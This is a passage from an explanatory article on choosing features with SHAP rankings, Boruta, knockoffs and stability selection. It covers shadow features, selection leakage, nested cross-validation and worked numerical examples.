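3. Give a hit to each real feature that scores higher than the best shadow.
4. Repeat with newly shuffled shadows, and count the hits.
5. Confirm a feature if it has significantly more hits than half the number of rounds, and reject it if it has significantly fewer. Features that are still undecided at the end stay undecided.

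A feature with 18 hits in 20 rounds would be confirmed, since a fair coin gives 18 or more heads in 20 tosses only about once in 5,000 attempts. A feature with 10 hits would remain undecided.

Shuffling a column breaks its link to every other feature as well as to the outcome. A shadow of X2 therefore contains no information about X1, while the real X2 contains a good deal. Any score that credits X2 for this information, such as its Shapley importance of 1.28, will put X2 far above its shadow in every round. A knockoff of X2 avoids this problem because it keeps the correlation with X1.

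In *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022) state that the null hypothesis matching this kind of shuffling is that the feature is independent of the outcome and of the other features. A feature that depends on either one violates this hypothesis, so rejecting it doesn't establish marginal relevance, let alone conditional relevance.

Correlation between features can also raise the importance scores of irrelevant ones. Müller and colleagues cite a simulation with 12 irrelevant features, in which the four that were strongly correlated got slightly higher permutation importance than the rest. The bias was larger for the scaled version that Boruta uses. Their own method, shadowVIMP, shuffles whole rows instead of separate columns, so the shadows are correlated with each other as the real features are. It also produces p-values, which Boruta does not. But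 the shadow of X2 still has no link to the real X1, so X2 would outscore it just as easily.

*Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) chose Boruta because it looks for all the features that carry a signal, including redundant ones, whereas methods such as the lasso look for a small set that predicts well. Boruta is therefore a poor choice when the goal is to drop redundant features.

The significance test in step 5 is also weaker than it looks, because it treats the rounds as independent coin tosses when every round uses the same patients and outcomes. Suppose 100 features are all irrelevant and independent, and each column's score reflects only its own chance association with the outcome. The best of the 100 real features and the best of 100 shadows then have the same distribution. In half of all datasets, the best real feature will score above the median of the best shadow, so it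 will win most of the rounds, and with enough rounds Boruta will confirm it. The expected number of false selections is only about 0.7 out of 100, but the chance of at least one is close to 50%, and more rounds won't reduce it. *Nonparametric IPSS* lists Boruta among the methods without theoretical control of false discoveries.

Two other packages use a different source of noise instead of shadows. Powershap adds one column of random numbers in each round and computes a p-value by ranking a feature's average score among the random columns' scores, as *LLpowershap* (2024) explains. Shapicant leaves the features alone and shuffles the outcome, as Kim and colleagues describe. Both methods estimate what a useless feature would score, and X2 scores higher than that, so neither would remove it. *LLpowershap* found that Boruta with SHAP selected the fewest features of the methods it compared on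 benchmark datasets, probably because beating the best shadow is harder than beating a typical one.

### How the methods compare in experiments

Comparisons of accuracy often find no clear winner. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) used importance scores to guide a program that builds new features. SHAP and the model's built-in coefficients tied in the vast majority of comparisons, and the coefficients took less computation. Scores based on refitting without a feature did worse when features were correlated, because each feature in a correlated pair looked dispensable.

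Kraev and colleagues' card fraud experiment also included a plain SHAP ranking. Its top 15 features gave an F1 score of 0.869, almost the same as shap-select achieved with six features, and recursive elimination with 15 features reached 0.857. These differences again amount to only a couple of errors, but the SHAP ranking took 7 seconds, while shap-select took 22 and Boruta took 96.

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark that ran 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets, with five set sizes and five prediction models. It included the lasso, LOCO and random forest importance but not SHAP, Boruta or knockoffs, so it shows only how well some alternatives to a SHAP ranking perform. Random forest importance, a single decision tree and the F-test gave the best combinations of accuracy and speed. The F-test scores each feature alone, so it measures marginal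 relevance. LOCO did poorly, partly because the benchmark limited each selection to one hour and filled any gaps with random features.

The choice of selection method mattered more than the choice of model. The improvement over a random set differed by at most 5.4 percentage points between models with the same selection method, but by 15.8 points between selection methods with the newest model.

Schäfer and colleagues also added columns of random noise to each dataset and counted how many of the selected features were original ones. The F-test also did best on this measure. But the measure counts every original column as a correct choice, so it would count both X1 and X2 in the three-feature example as correct. A method designed to remove redundant features did worse than random selection. The result is good evidence that simple tests can reject pure noise, but it doesn't show whether they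 can reject a proxy.

Researchers can learn more from simulations, because they know which features matter. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested three Shapley-based rankings of boosted trees on simulated data with six relevant features. They drew 100 bootstrap samples, kept the top six features in each, and measured how similar the sets were on a scale where random selection scores 0 and identical sets score 1.

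| Score | Stability, 100 cases per feature | Stability, 200 cases per feature | All six found, 200 cases per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.73 | 0.69 | rarely |
| SAGE | 0.74 | 0.81 | mostly |
| Shapley effects | 0.73 | 0.83 | mostly |

Cases are rows in the rarer of the two outcome classes. Shapley effects divide up the variance of the model's output. With 100 cases per feature, each of the three methods found the correct set at most occasionally. This experiment supports SAGE over mean absolute SHAP, though only on two closely related datasets. Every model had an AUC of 1.0, so an analyst who checked only predictive performance would not have noticed that the SHAP selection was wrong.

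*RoSHAP* (2026) reports a simulation with ten relevant features in which SHAP values from a single fitted model placed only four of them in the top 12 and gave the strongest one a score at or near zero. Averaging over models trained on resampled data recovered the relevant features more consistently. Resampling helps because a single fit can use one feature and leave out another almost by accident.

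### What stability can show

In real data the correct features are unknown, but an analyst can still check whether a selection stays similar when the sample changes. *An Integrated Machine Learning Framework for Multi-Disease Prediction with Feature Selection* trained models on five different splits of a dataset and compared the top 30 features by mean absolute SHAP. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.42 for a decision tree, 0.71 for a random forest and 0.61 for boosted trees. These averages correspond to about 18, 25 and 23 shared features out of 30, so about 12 of the decision tree's top 30 would have been different with another split.

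Chance overlap raises the Jaccard index when the sets are large relative to the number of available features. Two random sets of 10 features out of 20 share five on average, which gives an index of about a third. With 1,000 features to choose from, the index for two random sets of 10 is almost zero. The scale that Wallsberger and colleagues used corrects for this chance overlap.

A highly stable selection can still be wrong. In simulations by Zheng and Raskutti, the lasso made the same mistakes every time in two of the three nonlinear settings, so its Jaccard index was 1.00 even though its accuracy was poor. Likewise, with 10,000 rows of the three-feature example, a ranking by Shapley importance would put X2 ahead of X3 in almost every resample.

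Analysts can also choose features by stability selection, which runs a method on many random subsamples and keeps the features that it selects often enough. Zheng and Raskutti used random halves of the data and required a feature to be selected in at least 80% of them. This brought LOCO's false selections under control and raised its Jaccard index from about 0.7 to between 0.72 and 1.00. This worked because LOCO's false selections differed from one sample to the next. Stability selection wouldn't remove false selections that have a systematic cause.

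### When the only aim is prediction

Most objections to SHAP rankings matter little if the analyst cares only about accuracy and can test it on new data. With 30 features, a ranking reduces the billion or so possible sets to 30 candidates: the top feature, the top two, and so on. The analyst trains a model on each candidate set and keeps the smallest set that predicts well. The ranking doesn't need an error rate because it only supplies the candidates, which the analyst tests on held-out data.

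SHAP is a sensible way to propose candidate feature sets. TreeSHAP is fast, and SHAP values give credit to features that matter only in combination, such as the two coins in the exclusive-or. Redundancy also does little harm here. In the three-feature example, the candidates are X1, then X1 and X2, then all three. The best pair, X1 and X3, is not among them, but the full set predicts almost as well. If X2 costs nothing to collect, the analyst loses very little by keeping it.

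Held-out accuracy shows that a set of features is sufficient for good predictions, but not that each of them is necessary or that the discarded features are unrelated to the outcome.

### Selecting on the test rows

A held-out test is also unreliable if the test rows were used to choose the features. A common mistake is to rank the features on the whole dataset, keep the best, and then cross-validate a model on those features. The held-out rows in each fold have then already influenced which features the model uses.

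In *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated 50 people in two equal groups, with 5,000 features unrelated to the groups, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They kept the 100 features most correlated with the groups across all 50 people, then cross-validated a classifier that gives each person the group of the most similar other person. The average cross-validated error rate was 3%.

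Among 5,000 irrelevant features, the best 100 will separate the groups by chance, typically by about three quarters of a standard deviation each. Since the selection used all 50 people, the held-out people show this separation too. Together, the 100 features make the groups look far apart, but the separation would disappear in a new sample.

A SHAP ranking has the same weakness. The earlier linear example has 400 rows and 100 irrelevant features. If we rank the features by mean absolute SHAP on all 400 rows, keep ten, and then run five-fold cross-validation, those ten appear to explain about 5% of the variance. If we instead repeat the ranking inside each training fold, the model's error on held-out rows is over 10% larger than the error of always predicting the mean.

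The damage comes from using the test rows' *outcomes*. If the model was trained only on the training rows, averaging its absolute SHAP values over the test rows leaks nothing about their outcomes, because the calculation doesn't use them. Training the model on the test rows does use their outcomes, and so does computing SAGE on them. Kraev and colleagues say that almost all selection methods based on Shapley values work on the same rows the model was trained on, without a separate validation set.

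Choosing the best of 30 candidate sets by cross-validation also makes the winner look slightly too good, because it wins partly by luck. The analyst therefore needs some rows that are not used to rank features or choose the set size. Nested cross-validation provides them without giving up a fixed block of data. An outer loop sets rows aside for testing, and the whole selection, including any inner cross-validation, runs on the rest. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) combines nested cross-validation with stability selection, and uses SHAP only to interpret the final model after it is trained.

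### A working order, with an example

Suppose we have 500 rows of the three-feature example, with noise of variance 1. We add an exact copy of X1 in different units and 20 columns of pure noise, for a total of 24 features. The numbers below are expected values, so a particular dataset would give slightly different ones.

**State the goal.** We want the smallest set of features that predicts as well as all of them, so we need conditional relevance.

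Grouping near-duplicates doesn't use the outcome, so we can safely do it before splitting the data. X1 and its copy have a correlation of 1, so we keep whichever is cheaper to collect. X2 has a correlation of only 0.8 with X1, so we treat it as a separate feature. That leaves 23 features.

We hold out 100 rows and divide the other 400 into five folds. In each round of cross-validation, we train on 320 rows and check the result on the other 80.

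**Rank or test inside each fold.** A ranking by Shapley importance gives about 2.72 for X1, 1.28 for X2 and 1.00 for X3, with the noise columns near 0.01. With only 320 rows, X2 and X3 may change places in some folds. The expected squared errors on held-out rows follow from Wan and colleagues' formula for the cost of extra features in a linear regression:

| Features | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
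| X1 | 2.006 |
| X1, X2 | 2.013 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 1.009 |
| all 23 | 1.078 |
| X1, X3 | 1.006 |

If prediction were the only goal, we could stop at the top three. To find out whether we need X2, we test it directly with the generalised covariance measure. On the 400 rows, the test statistic T averages about 12 for X1 and X3, and 0 for X2 and the noise columns. We test 23 features, so a Bonferroni correction raises the cut-off for T from 1.96 to about 3.06. X1 and X3 are well above this, and the chance of selecting even one of the other 21 features is below 5%.

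We train a new model on the selected features, X1 and X3, using all 400 rows. Keeping the old model and setting the dropped features to their averages would be a poor substitute, because the old model may have split the effect of X1 between X1 and X2.

On the locked rows, the new model has an expected squared error of 1.005, with a standard error of 0.14. Comparing two models row by row is more informative, because the same noise affects both. The model with X1 and X2 is worse than the new model by about 1.0, with a standard error of 0.25, so 100 rows are enough to rule it out. The new model's error differs from that of the model with all three features by only 0.003, with a standard error of 0.01. This can't show that X2 is useless, but it does show that dropping X2 raises the expected squared error by at most about 0.02.

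To check stability, we repeat the whole selection on 100 random halves of the 400 rows and count how often each feature is selected. X1 and X3 should be selected in nearly all of the halves, and the other features rarely. A rule that keeps the top two features by Shapley importance would select X1 and X2 in most halves. The report should give the selection frequencies and name the null hypothesis, the test and the correction for multiple testing.

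The steps are the same with real data, but the results are less tidy. *Predictors of guideline-concordant treatment intensification in metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer* ran recursive elimination separately inside each outer training sample. Insurance coverage for newer hormonal drugs survived in every sample, the share of biopsy cores with cancer in 71%, the patient's state of residence in 46% and smoking history in 45%. The final run on the complete dataset dropped state of residence and kept the other three, although state of residence had survived slightly more often than smoking history. Readers can see this only because the study published the frequencies, and they can reasonably trust insurance coverage as a predictor much more than smoking history.

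### Judging a published selection

Many papers don't give enough information to follow these steps. In their audit of 33 biomedical papers, Kim and colleagues found that 85% showed a SHAP summary plot, but only 18% plotted how a feature's SHAP value changes with the feature's own value. Researchers in this sample mostly used SHAP to rank features, the use for which the lack of statistical inference matters most.

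A reader can first check whether the paper selected features before it split the data. If it did, the reported accuracy is probably too high, and the demonstration with 5,000 features shows how large the error can be. If the selection used only the training data, the reader can then look for the full model's accuracy on the same test rows. An AUC of 0.85 with eight features means little unless we know how much the other features would have added.

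The wording of the conclusion matters too, and *Maternal Plasma Proteomic Signatures Distinguish Preeclampsia from Healthy Pregnancy* is a good example. It reports how often each protein was selected across the outer folds and presents the SHAP ranking from its final model as descriptive, with no claim about performance.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems. *Clinical characteristics of pyogenic liver abscess patients with multiple organ dysfunction syndrome* ran the lasso, Boruta and recursive elimination on its training data. It then trained boosted trees on every feature that any of the three had chosen and kept the top eight by mean absolute SHAP. These were exactly the features that all three methods had selected. The study rightly kept this work within the training set. But all four methods used the same patients, so they would all tend to pick a marker that happened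 to track the outcome in those patients. Finding the same eight features in different patients would be much stronger evidence.

*Proteomic signatures of smoking and their associations with risk of incident diseases* shows how a reasonable method can lead to an overstated claim. The researchers wanted all the blood proteins that help to predict whether someone smokes. They ran Boruta with mean absolute SHAP for 200 rounds and kept proteins that scored higher than the best shadow. Boruta suits this goal because a redundant protein can still be part of the biology. Running 200 rounds reduces the effect of random variation in training and shuffling.

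Boruta can't rule out chance, although the paper says that the comparison with shadows selects proteins while "ensuring their predictive importance is not due to random chance". All 200 rounds used the same people, so a protein linked to smoking only by chance in that sample could outscore the shadows in round after round. Most of the selected proteins may well be truly linked to smoking, because the sample is large and smoking strongly affects the blood. But the method shows only that these proteins outscored shuffled columns in this dataset. To estimate how many were selected by chance, the researchers would need a test with a stated error rate, or a second group of people in whom to repeat the selection.
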